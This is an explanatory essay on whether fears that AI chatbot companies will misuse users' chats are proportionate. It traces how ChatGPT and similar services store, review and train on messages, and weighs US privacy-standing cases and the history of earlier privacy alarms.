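# Are fears that AI chatbot companies will misuse personal data proportionate to the evidence?

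## What happens to a chat, and what people fear will happen to it

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Their providers, the companies that run the models and receive what users type, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about the service's memory. People tell it about their symptoms, debts, contracts and quarrels. Providers keep much of this and often train new models on it, and many people worry about what else the companies might do with it. Others consider the worry speculative, another alarm about a new technology. Knowing where a message goes helps in judging between these views.

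### The path of a message

Suppose a warehouse worker with a personal ChatGPT account types that a psychiatrist has prescribed lithium, names the employer, and asks whether a workplace drug test will detect the lithium. Along with the message, OpenAI receives the worker's IP address, browser, time of request, device identifiers and rough location, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026).

Software then combines the conversation so far, the new message and sometimes notes from earlier chats into the text that the model will work on. The model computes a reply from that text and its weights, the numbers fixed by training. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) describes models as "stateless function calls", meaning that the output depends on the input and the model retains nothing afterwards. He quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic,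 who explained that tens of thousands of servers load the same model file, which never changes once loaded. So the worker's prescription does not alter the model during the chat, and a customer who asks about lithium a minute later gets an answer from the same weights. Willison has met people who spent weeks pasting documents into ChatGPT in the mistaken belief that this would train it.

OpenAI stores a user's messages, uploaded files and the chatbot's replies in a chat log. On a personal account, the log stays until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Automated programs also scan it, since the company reserves the right to monitor any content for fraud, crime and misuse. On the service it sells to software developers, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can hold prompts, replies and the outputs of classifiers, programs that sort text into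 categories such as harmless or suspicious. OpenAI has said that the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, may go on to a human reviewer.

People read other chats too. OpenAI says its authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models unless the user has opted out. It warns users, "Please do not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed". Google employs reviewers to read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. This does not by itself remove what the user typed, such as the names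 of an employer and a drug.

The memory feature may save a note such as "takes lithium". OpenAI launched it in April 2024 as a list of saved details, which ChatGPT added to mostly when given a strong cue such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". Since April 2025, a background process has also used past chats to build a picture of the user without being asked, and the 2026 version relies on that process far more. Willison calls the technique a "relatively simple prompting trick". The service adds the notes to the text the model receives in later chats, without changing the model's weights.

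The notes can still be detailed. *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, reproduces parts of a summary that Willison got ChatGPT to print about himself in 2025, when he mostly used a different chatbot. The summary included his home town, his fondness for pelicans and his experiments with prickly pear syrup in cocktails. It also included things he had never typed, such as his average message length and a count of 30 recent messages of "good interaction quality" and 9 bad ones.

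Weeks or months later, the company may also use the chat log to train a later model, which means adjusting that model's weights. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) confirms that ChatGPT conversations are used this way unless the user opts out. OpenAI (2025) says it first separates chats from accounts and filters out identifying information. The privacy risk depends heavily on exactly how the logs are used, and outsiders know little about that. Willison (2023), in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, found his best clue in OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People wrote good answers to customers' prompts and ranked the model's own attempts, and OpenAI trained on the results. This process exposes prompts to the people doing the ranking, but Willison saw little risk that a prompt would resurface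 in a later model's output. He could not tell whether OpenAI used ChatGPT's logs in the same way.

### Four places where the words can sit

By this point the prescription may be in the current conversation, the memory notes, the stored log and, in diluted form, a later model's weights. People who argue about chatbot privacy are often thinking of different places on this list. The difference becomes clear when the worker has second thoughts and tries to delete the message.

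When a user opens a new chat, the model no longer receives the text of the previous one, but the log remains. Deleting a chat removes it from the user's screen at once and from OpenAI's systems within about a month, unless the company has to keep it for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it (removed names and other direct identifiers). Files the user saved separately are not deleted with the chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so the user has to remove both.

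Users cannot delete anything from a model's weights. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a chat that the user has deleted, but its *How long do you store my data?* acknowledges that the data remains in models already trained and in training runs under way. How much of the data a model retains is disputed. OpenAI maintains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its models keep no copies of their training data and only adjust their parameters to reflect patterns in it. Researchers have tested such claims by looking for memorisation, a model's retention of specific training text.

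ChatGPT's privacy settings follow the same divisions. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that switching off "Improve the model for everyone", the training setting, neither deletes nor hides saved chats, so it doesn't protect them from hackers. Memory has a separate switch. Temporary chats offer the broadest protection because OpenAI keeps them out of the chat history, memory and training, though it may still hold a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

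### Consumer and business tiers

The worker is on the consumer tier, the services that providers offer to individuals. On the business tier, organisations sign a contract for either a workplace version of the chatbot or an API, a connection through which a company's own software sends text to the model. Both tiers may well use the same model. OpenAI does not train on business customers' content unless they opt in, and that content is covered by a customer agreement instead of the consumer privacy policy. Individuals who worry that a provider will change its terms later cannot buy a contract that freezes them, but Willison notes that a customer who spends enough can.

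Business text still ends up in the abuse-monitoring logs by default. Customers whom OpenAI approves can have zero data retention, which means the company keeps neither prompts nor replies after processing a request, except for images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. In 2026 providers disagreed over whether they could keep offering this for their strongest models. From 9 June, Anthropic kept every prompt and reply for 30 days on models such as Claude Fable 5, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. OpenAI accepted this reason but proposed a different solution, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

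OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes that remedy. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. By November Anthropic was offering eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option for its Fable models while it prepared its own system. Anthropic's rule did not affect consumer plans, because the company stores consumers' chats anyway.

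Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can also open its members' content, whereas consumer accounts have no such administrators. If the worker had asked about lithium on an account provided by the warehouse company, the employer could have read the question.

### Five fears

"Misuse" covers at least five different events:

- Another user gets my words out of the model. The provider trains a later model on my chats, the model memorises some of the text, and a stranger's question brings it out again. Researchers call this extraction. It depends on the weights.
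- Strangers see my chats through a leak, whether from an attack, a bug or a link that turns out to be public. It depends on the log. A bug of this kind struck in early 2023, when ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats.
- Company staff read them. This takes in the authorised reviewers described above as well as the employee who looks without permission.
- Police, courts or litigants obtain them. OpenAI's policy allows disclosure where the law requires it, and also where the company determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken the law or its terms.
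- The company exploits or sells them. OpenAI says that it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. It does personalise the adverts that it shows on its Free and Go plans, and its policy lets it pass personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy or other restructuring.

Each of these fears can be true or false independently of the others. Even if models almost never repeated a user's words, a court could still order a company to hand over the chat log, and opting out of training doesn't prevent the log from being stolen.

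A fear is proportionate when it matches how likely the feared event is, how bad it would be and how many people it would reach. If N people use a service, each has a chance p of experiencing the event in a given year, and the event does harm s on average, then the expected yearly harm is roughly N × p × s. Suppose a service has 500 million users and each has a one-in-a-million chance of the event each year, so that about 500 people a year are affected. This is a nuisance if a stranger glimpses the title of one of their chats, but serious if they lose their jobs. In the serious case, a regulator may reasonably act even though any one user can reasonably ignore the risk.

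The averages hide a lot of variation between users. Someone who asks for recipes has less to lose than the worker with the prescription. For several of the five fears, nobody outside the company can estimate p. People may therefore fear too much or too little. "People both overestimate and underestimate what companies are doing", Willison wrote in *The AI trust crisis* (2023).

### The sceptical and the worried position

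Many people avoid chatbots because they believe that ChatGPT absorbs whatever they type and could repeat it to another user. Sceptics argue that this is wrong. They say providers have little reason to want private details in their training data, and a company caught training on data it had promised not to use would suffer serious damage. Willison likens the suspicion that OpenAI does so anyway to the old belief that Facebook listens through phone microphones to choose adverts. That belief persists even though phone operating systems block hidden listening, researchers can audit what an app sends, and Facebook has cheaper ways to target people. Because of such mistaken beliefs, people give up useful tools, and lawmakers may regulate against imaginary risks while neglecting real ones. By April 2025, Willison (2025) was calling belief in vendors' promises not to train on user data "a huge competitive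 advantage".

People who worry about their data can accept all of that account of the mechanism. A chat does not train the model as it happens, but the log exists, the provider may train on it later, and the terms may change. In June 2023 Willison tried to write something reassuring but gave up. The makers of closed models would not disclose what they trained on, so he lacked the information to "credibly declare these concerns unfounded". His essay of the following year corrected the mistaken picture of how training works but did not withdraw that admission. It also includes a section of reasons to worry anyway, among them vague terms, defaults that enrol users in training, and logs that a security breach could expose. His microphone comparison is also weaker than it looks, because researchers can audit a phone's traffic but outsiders cannot audit a training run.

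The sensitivity of what people type is another reason for concern. Schneier, looking at the pelican dossier, foresaw "a whole new world of intimate surveillance". OpenAI tells policymakers that conversations with AI deserve something like the privilege that protects other confidential conversations. In effect, it is admitting that the material is that sensitive and that the protection is missing.

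Both sides could accept nearly all the facts about logs, notes and weights, but they disagree about how much a merely possible harm should count.

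## Does a privacy risk count before anyone is hurt?

People who call a fear speculative may mean that the feared event is unlikely, or only that it has not happened yet and nobody can prove that it will. A house on a flood plain is at risk even if it has never flooded. Sceptics often treat the lack of proven victims as proof that the risk is low. Worried users tend to make the opposite mistake and assume that a company will probably misuse a chat because it could.

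American lawyers have argued for decades over what makes an injury speculative, because a federal judge who finds an injury speculative has to dismiss the case. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court takes to mean that plaintiffs need standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, particular to them, and actual or imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court could put right. An injury is concrete if judges accept it as real enough to sue over. Three Supreme Court decisions between 2013 and 2021 established how these requirements apply to personal data.

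### From wiretaps to credit reports

In 2008 Congress made it easier for US intelligence agencies to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued the day it became law. They dealt with people overseas whom the agencies might well be watching, and said that to protect these contacts they had given up some calls and emails and would have to travel to meet them in person. The Supreme Court ruled against the group by five votes to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013).

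An appeals court had ruled that a reasonable likelihood of interception was enough. The majority required the injury to be "certainly impending" and listed what would have to happen first. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, and do so under the 2008 law rather than some other power. The special court that oversees such surveillance would have to approve the procedures. The interception would then have to succeed and capture conversations that included the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had also spent money on precautions, but the majority held that people "cannot manufacture standing" by paying to avoid a hypothetical harm. In a footnote, the majority conceded that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough, but did not explain how large a risk that is.

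The reasoning about steps has some force. If a harm needs five things to happen and each has an even chance, the harm happens one time in 32. But the majority was judging a single route to the harm. It counted the government's other ways of listening in against the plaintiffs, who had challenged only one method. Those other methods give a lawyer who does not want the government to overhear a client more reason to worry. Similarly, the employer of the warehouse worker who asked about lithium might learn of the prescription from a breach, a public link, a workplace account or a court filing. Each route may be improbable, but the worker's total risk is roughly the sum of their probabilities.

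The next case concerned Spokeo, a website whose background profiles employers used to check job applicants. Its profile of Thomas Robins described him as wealthy, married with children and working in a professional field. He said this was false and made him look overqualified for the jobs he wanted and unlikely to relocate. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people collect between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving any loss. But in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court majority held that a "bare procedural violation" of the Act is not enough to sue in federal court. They gave the example of a wrong zip code, which they could hardly imagine hurting anyone. They accepted that an intangible injury, and sometimes a risk of injury, can be concrete. Judges were to ask whether the injury resembled one that courts had traditionally recognised, and to give weight to Congress's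 view.

The justices sent the case back, and the appeals court decided that Robins's injury was concrete. *Privacy Harms* (2022), by the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, describes conflicting decisions by other judges. One appeals court denied standing to a job applicant whom an employer had rejected without first showing him his credit report. Another granted standing to applicants whom a transport authority had rejected without showing them their background checks.

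The third case began in 2011, when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car. According to National Review (2021), the dealer's credit check produced an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of threats to national security. Ramirez sued TransUnion, the credit bureau that issued the alert, on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried similar false alerts. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all, according to Solove and Citron's *Standing and Privacy Harms* (2021).

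In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the class action could sue over false alerts that flagged them as potential terrorists, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same alerts in their files but could not sue. *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, quotes the majority's view that "the retention of information lawfully obtained, without further disclosure" has traditionally given no grounds for a lawsuit. According to *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the risk that TransUnion might later send out the other files could support a request for a court order to prevent it, but not a claim for damages. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought it was common sense that receiving a letter identifying you as a potential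 terrorist is harmful.

If a chatbot provider lawfully stores the lithium question and shows it to nobody, the worker is in much the same position as the 6,332. If the log reaches outsiders, the worker is more like the 1,853. The case is harder if an employee reads the log out of curiosity. The majority gave no weight to disclosures within a company, but it was comparing the false alerts to defamation, which requires publication. American courts also recognise a wrong called intrusion upon seclusion, roughly prying into someone's private affairs, and Solove and Citron point out that it requires no disclosure.

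The justices did not try to estimate a probability in any of the three cases. They explained in *Clapper* that standing exists to stop judges from taking over the work of Congress and the president. Article III does not bind state courts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, can act against a practice that is merely "likely" to cause substantial injury. It counts a small harm to many people as substantial, though it usually leaves out emotional harm. A sceptic can therefore cite these rulings to show that most chatbot users have nothing to sue over in federal court today, but not to show that their fears are unfounded.

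### Small, scattered and late

Citron and Solove think judges have been looking for the wrong kind of injury. Courts readily recognize harm when one person has lost money or broken a leg. Privacy violations more often cause annoyance, anxiety or a slightly worse deal for millions of people at once. The damage may also come late. If one company improperly passes personal data to another, the recipient may do nothing with it, or may use it harmfully after the deadline for suing has passed.

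Citron and Solove summarise their earlier work on data breaches in the same article. People whose data has been stolen often sue before anyone has used it for fraud, and many judges then see no injury. If fraud does follow, the victims struggle to show which breach supplied the data. Citron and Solove answer that people treat risk itself as a loss in other areas, since they buy insurance against it and see doctors to monitor it. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and each year one in 10,000 loses $1,000 because of a leaked log. The expected annual loss is $50 million in total but only ten cents per user, which nobody would go to court over.

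The demand for tangible harm also leads to odd lawsuits. In a case against Apple over apps that collected iPhone users' data without consent, the court accepted that the users had suffered harm because the transmissions drained their batteries and used up storage, though hardly anyone objects to secret data collection for those reasons.

Citron and Solove sort privacy harms into seven types. The chatbot examples in this table are hypothetical.

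| Type | What it covers | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Injury or death | A woman asks for help planning a move, and a violent ex-partner finds her new address in a leaked log |
| Economic | Loss of money or value | A thief uses an uploaded bank statement to borrow in the user's name |
| Reputational | Lower standing in the community | Colleagues come across a public link to a chat about the user's drinking |
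| Psychological | Distress or disturbance | After a breach, the warehouse worker spends months dreading a call from the manager |
| Autonomy | Manipulation, coercion, lost control, broken expectations, missing information, chilling effects | A user stops asking about a lump after learning that staff may read chats |
| Discrimination | Unequal treatment | A lender buys profiles drawn from chats and rejects applicants who seem to be pregnant |
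| Relationship | Damage to ties between people | A man reads his brother's chats about him in a court filing |

Judges readily accept physical, economic and reputational harm once it has happened, but are reluctant to accept the risk of it as harm. Such risks can be real. A man obsessed with Amy Boyer bought her work address from Docusearch, a data broker, then went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that brokers owe a duty of care to the people whose details they sell, because it is foreseeable that stalkers will buy them.

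A fear can still be excessive even with a list of harms this long, because a harm can be almost certain and still be minor. A provider that trains on chats by default arguably takes some control away from everyone who missed the setting. That may well count as a harm to autonomy that has already happened to millions of people, but for most of them its severity is close to zero, and someone who is very worried about it is overreacting.

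Counting anxiety as a harm raises a harder problem, because a groundless fear would then seem to produce the injury that justifies it. The *Clapper* majority saw this danger in the plaintiffs' travel costs. Solove and Citron partly answer it by appealing to what would distress a reasonable person, such as being falsely labeled a terrorist. But whether a reasonable person would dread a chat log depends on what happens to chat logs, and their theory of harm includes no evidence about that. Someone who wrongly believes that ChatGPT absorbs each message feels real distress but has still misjudged the risk.

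The two professors would require proof of harm only where plaintiffs want compensation, not where the suit aims to deter lawbreaking. They acknowledge that paying a few cents each to a billion people could bankrupt a company, do the recipients little good and scare other firms away from useful services. In terms of the earlier formula, N × p × s, they argue that N is enormous and s is rarely zero. That answers the sceptic who says nobody has been wronged because nobody has lost money, but not one who says p is tiny, because the professors do not estimate p.

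### What judges did after TransUnion

Critics expected *TransUnion* to severely weaken the enforcement of privacy law. To test this, Emily Hua, then a recent Harvard law graduate, ran two keyword searches on the legal database Westlaw for federal decisions from 2018 to 2024 that dealt with privacy, a statute and standing (*How Close Is Close Enough*, *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, 2026). The searches returned 824 decisions. Hua dropped those that did not concern personal information, included no claim under a statute, or had lost their force on appeal, then read the remaining 579 and recorded whether the judge found a concrete injury in each. A case counted as a success even if the judge found one for only some of the claims or plaintiffs.

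Judges found a concrete injury in 63.4% of the 224 decisions before *TransUnion* and in 56.9% of the 355 after it. Hua calls the effect slight, but the difference may be due to chance. The article reports no significance test, and a standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

The fall also comes from suits under one law, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which restrains debt collectors. Plaintiffs in these suits passed the test in 23 of 32 cases before *TransUnion* and in 24 of 98 afterwards. In the other cases, the success rate rose from about 62% to about 69%. Many of the later debt plaintiffs complained of disclosure without alleging that any particular outsider had seen their information. Of the 42 who compared their injury to public disclosure of private facts, one succeeded.

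Plaintiffs who could show that their data had reached someone did far better. California's consumer privacy statute lets people sue only after a breach, and after *TransUnion*, judges found a concrete injury in 11 of the 12 cases that invoked it. They also found one in all ten cases under a 1988 law on video rental records, which people now use against websites that share viewing histories. Judges split over website tracking under California's wiretapping law, partly over how personal the data was. One found that searches for flight prices on JetBlue's site were not personal enough. Another accepted a claim against Disney over pages viewed, searches and purchases that the company could link to a named person. Asking a chatbot about the drug lithium from a logged-in account reveals more than the data in either case.

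The searches missed some cases and could not count people who never sued or who went to state court instead. The success rate dropped to 47% in 2022 and was back at 63% by 2024, so plaintiffs may also have adapted, as Hua suggests. An earlier study, which Hua cites, covered 2000 to 2020 and found a statistically significant drop after *Spokeo*, from about 45% to 37.5%. It selected cases differently, so its percentages are not comparable with Hua's. Still, federal judges accepted more than half of the statutory claims in Hua's sample as concrete even after *TransUnion*, so sceptics cannot fairly say the courts have found privacy harm speculative in general.

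### What an absence of reports shows

Users may not know about some harms, because they can't see whether an employee opened a chat or whether a profile drawn from it influenced a decision elsewhere. The *Clapper* plaintiffs had the same problem, and lost partly because they had no evidence that anyone was intercepting their calls. Citron and Solove call this a cruel irony, since the government knew the answer and had classified it. During the argument, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately. The majority found this "puzzling" because the plaintiffs had the burden of proof, and because a terrorist could otherwise find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit.

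A lack of reported misuse is stronger evidence against misuse when misuse would be likely to come to light. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that staff at a provider are improperly reading chats. If such reading would have only a 5% chance of coming to light within a year, a year without reports should lower the estimate to about 19%. If it would have a 90% chance, the estimate should fall to about 2%. If p is the starting estimate and d is the chance of detection, the new estimate is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). This can never be larger than p, so a lack of reports is not evidence of a cover-up.

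The value of d differs a great deal among the five fears. Outsiders can find public links with a search engine, researchers can query a model to see whether it repeats its training text, and court orders for chat logs usually leave a public record. For these three fears, a lack of reports after a serious search is some evidence against the fear. The other two, snooping by staff and the quiet use of chats to build profiles, would normally come out only through a whistleblower, a lawsuit or a regulator with the power to demand documents. Victims may not detect the harm either. A worker who loses a promotion because a manager saw the lithium question may never learn the reason, and the case would then be missing from any count of chatbot harms.

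Sceptics would therefore strengthen their case most with searches that could have found misuse and did not. An independent auditor might take a random sample of accounts and check the provider's access records. If none of 30,000 accounts showed improper access and the records were complete, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 10,000. On a service with 500 million users, up to about 50,000 people could still have been affected. A regulator's investigation that found no misuse would also support the sceptics, as would a large breach after which fraud among the affected users did not rise.

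The best evidence for these fears would be internal documents or access logs showing that a company had used chats in a way it had promised not to, or a victim who could trace a lost job or a fraud to a particular chat. One such case would prove that misuse happens, but showing that it happens often would require knowing how many accounts investigators had examined to find it. Terms that allow a company to use chats in a harmful way are weaker evidence, though they do remove one obstacle to misuse.

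Providers hold most of the records that would settle the matter, and the reason for secrecy in *Clapper* mostly does not apply to them. A company could tell users whenever staff opened their chats, except users under investigation for abuse, without revealing anything to spies. Until companies or auditors provide evidence of that kind, opinions about what happens inside these companies will depend heavily on how likely people thought misuse was to begin with. Many sceptics base their initial estimate on history, arguing that privacy alarms about new technologies routinely prove false.

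## What happened after earlier privacy alarms

Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn made the fullest case of this kind in *The Privacy Panic Cycle*, a 2015 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that tends to oppose early regulation of technology. They argue that fear of a new technology follows a cycle similar to one described by the consulting firm Gartner, in which excitement about an invention soars and collapses before people find practical uses for it. In the stage they call "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology and hardly anyone worries. "Rising Panic" starts when privacy advocates sound the alarm and journalists and politicians amplify it. During "Deflating Fears", people try the product, like it and relax. By "Moving On", most have stopped worrying.

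Castro and McQuinn mainly argue that dire warnings about privacy "routinely fail to materialize", and that people forget the warnings were wrong, so the next invention frightens them just as much. They also argue that this fear holds back new technology. They report that seven out of ten consumers said privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer and camera, and they partly blame privacy advocates for delays to smart electricity meters and electronic identity cards in the United States. In ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?*, Castro wants lawmakers to step in when there is clear harm, and advocates to concentrate on harm that has already happened.

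*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) puts ChatGPT on the same curve and asks lawmakers to hold off on rules aimed at generative AI. It gives a good example of a false privacy alarm. The campaign group Access Now said Microsoft had trained a speech generator, Vall-E, by secretly listening to people's Teams calls, but the company had used a public collection of audio. Most of the paper's history, though, concerns fears that novels, records and films would corrupt the young or put musicians out of work, so the historical case on personal data still depends on the 2015 report.

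### Why worry fades

The privacy panic cycle tracks how worried people are, not how many are harmed. ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016) relies on changes in opinion. In a 2005 survey, 15% of people agreed with employers using cameras to catch thieves among their staff. In Pew's survey a decade later, 54% of Americans found this acceptable. ITIF admits that the two surveys used different methods. Even if the shift is real, it shows that people got used to the cameras, and neither survey counted workers whom managers had watched for other reasons.

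*Privacy Nicks* (2024), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, offers a gloomier explanation for the same curve. Many small intrusions, each too slight to provoke resistance, gradually condition people to accept constant surveillance. Worry would fall whether people had grown used to a harmless technology or resigned to a harmful one, so polls of this sort can't show which has happened.

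Adam Thierer, an ally who has written at length against "technopanics" and spoke at the report's launch, complained in the Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015) that Castro and McQuinn avoid the question of what harm would be serious enough to panic about. Without an answer, "fail to materialize" can mean that nothing bad happened or only that the worst prediction did not come true. Castro says in ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015) that wildly exaggerated claims "never fully materialize", but that could also be true of a warning that was mostly right.

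New Zealand's privacy commissioner, whose office enforces the country's privacy law, published a reply that November. In *Panic in Privacy City*, Henwood (2015) objects that Castro and McQuinn ignore the effects of alarms. He argues that warnings lead to laws, social norms and safer designs, so fear of an event may prevent it. He also points out that organisations list unlikely but severe events in their risk registers without expecting most of them to happen. His example is the Jeep hack of 2015, in which researchers took control of a car remotely after years of unheeded security warnings. That alarm was useful, but it concerned security, not privacy, and a single example is weak evidence of how often alarms work.

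The panelists at the ITIF launch all agreed that government uses of technology deserve more care, as an exception to the theory. One worried that officials would cite the report to justify violating people's privacy. The exception is hard to limit to governments, since officials can demand records that companies hold.

### Kodaks, transistors and radio tags

Castro and McQuinn chose these historical examples themselves, so nobody can accuse their critics of picking them with hindsight. The oldest is the Kodak, the portable camera that George Eastman launched in 1888. That summer, the *Hartford Courant* warned that a respectable citizen could no longer enjoy himself without the risk that someone would photograph him and show the picture to his Sunday school pupils (quoted in Castro and McQuinn's report and reproduced by the business blog Empoprise-BI, 2015). Newspapers complained of "Kodak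 fiends".

The "camera fiends" people feared did exist, but society survived them. By 1905 Eastman's company had sold 1.2 million cameras, and nearly a third of Americans had taken up photography, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. A few did worse than embarrass people. In 1888 the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer for selling pictures that put women's heads on other women's naked bodies.

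The fear of the Kodak portable camera was partly justified, but it missed the more serious harm done by businesses. Advertisers wanted women's faces, and because commercial modelling did not yet exist, they bought portraits from photographers without asking the sitters. Abigail Roberson, a teenager, found her face on a neighbour's bag of flour, and the company had put up the same advert 25,000 times around her home town. Elizabeth Peck, an Iowa widow who never drank, appeared in newspapers across the country as a nurse who recommended Duffy's whiskey. Peck had sat for her portrait in a studio, so the portable camera was not to blame.

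The transistor, which Bell Laboratories developed in the late 1940s, made electronic parts small and cheap, and people feared that anyone could now hide a microphone anywhere. Engineers did build microphones smaller than sugar cubes, and police, private detectives and companies used them. In 1965 the detective Harold Lipset amazed a Senate hearing with a bug hidden in a martini olive, which had recorded his opening statement. But nobody could substantiate the more frightening figures, such as the claim that hidden microphones featured in a third of divorce cases in major cities, and a much-discussed eavesdropping laser turned out to be a rumour. The fear was therefore justified for suspects, business rivals and unfaithful spouses but exaggerated for most other people. In 1968 Congress outlawed most private bugging and required the police to get a warrant, so the law may have calmed people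 as much as familiarity did.

The sceptics' best example is RFID, which uses small chips to identify objects by radio, as in contactless travel cards. In the mid-2000s people feared that shops would use tags in clothes and groceries to track customers, and some feared that governments would force citizens to have chips implanted. Neither has happened on any scale. Frith, in *Radio-Frequency Identification*, notes that public attention peaked around 2007, when few shops used the tags, and had almost vanished by the time many did. He knows of no major RFID scandal in retail in the past ten years.

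The alarm over RFID tags looks like a false one, though the protesters had real grounds to object. Walmart tested a "smart shelf" in Massachusetts that photographed customers when they picked up a tagged product. After a consumer group protested, the company decided not to use it more widely. Benetton ended a trial in 2003 for the same reason. At least four US states banned compulsory implants. Frith suggests that protests may have scared companies into better practices, or that data from phones and credit cards made the tags uninteresting, but says it's impossible to know.

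### The six technologies of 2015

Castro and McQuinn also placed six newer technologies on their curve: drones, facial recognition, connected cars, behavioural advertising, wearable devices and the Internet of Things (household objects with an internet connection). They named these before anyone knew how matters would turn out, so the list is a fairer test of the theory than any collection of famous scandals.

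People feared that facial recognition would let strangers and officials identify anyone from a photo. In January 2020 *The New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI had copied billions of pictures from the web to offer police that service. The UK's privacy regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that in October 2026 the company was still fighting the penalty and an order to delete data, which it said could end its business. Misidentification has hurt a small number of people badly. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 after a faulty match, and the city later paid him $300,000.

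In 2016 ITIF expected drivers to worry less about insurers monitoring them through connected cars as they got used to the practice. In March 2024 *The New York Times* reported that General Motors had been passing records of customers' braking, acceleration and speed to data brokers, who sold them to insurers. Some drivers learned of it only when their premiums rose. The FTC later barred General Motors for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies.

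Behavioural advertising tracks what people do online and where they take their phones. Customs and immigration agencies have since acquired phone location data, some of it generated by advertising, according to Cushing and Masnick on the technology blog Techdirt. The clearest case involving household devices is Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company. The FTC alleged in 2023 that one Ring employee had watched thousands of videos belonging to at least 81 women, and the company paid $5.8 million. Wearables caused a harm that few had foreseen when a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava revealed the layout of military bases in 2018. Drones have annoyed many neighbours but have not caused a scandal on this scale.

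On a rough count, seven of Castro and McQuinn's nine examples led to documented harm of about the kind people feared, or to something related. The exceptions are RFID in shops and drones. The count depends on judgement, and its standard is low, because one confirmed victim is enough. The most excited critics had warned that privacy would disappear altogether, which did not happen in any of the nine cases. The examples therefore support the view that catastrophes rarely arrive, but they contradict the claim that the warnings routinely come to nothing.

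### Wiretaps and bulk surveillance

The telephone had been in use for decades before people learned how common wiretapping was. In 1955 New York police uncovered a wiretapping operation on 55th Street. Pfizer had paid it more than $60,000 to spy on two rival drug companies, according to the history site Bunk, but most of the tapped lines belonged to private individuals, some of them targets for blackmail. The following year, Pennsylvania lawyers commissioned Samuel Dash, a former prosecutor who had defended police wiretapping, to investigate the practice across the country.

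His team's book, *The Eavesdroppers* (1959), confirmed the fear and increased it. Plainclothes police in New York were placing as many as 100 illegal taps a day, far more than official estimates. More than 60 private detectives around Los Angeles advertised illegal tapping in the yellow pages. Phone companies understated the problem to keep their customers' confidence, and some of the best tappers were their own linemen. A federal law had restricted wiretapping since 1934, but prosecutors had brought only one person to trial under it in 25 years. Following Castro's rule of waiting for clear harm before acting would have meant a long wait, because the organisations with the evidence were hiding it.

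State surveillance followed a similar course. From 1945 American telegraph companies gave intelligence agencies copies of international telegrams, in an operation called Shamrock that investigators exposed only in 1975. PBS notes that more than 25 years then passed without a new allegation of domestic spying by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. A sceptic in 2000 could reasonably have concluded that reform had worked. In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the agency had been monitoring, without warrants, the international calls and emails of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people in the United States.

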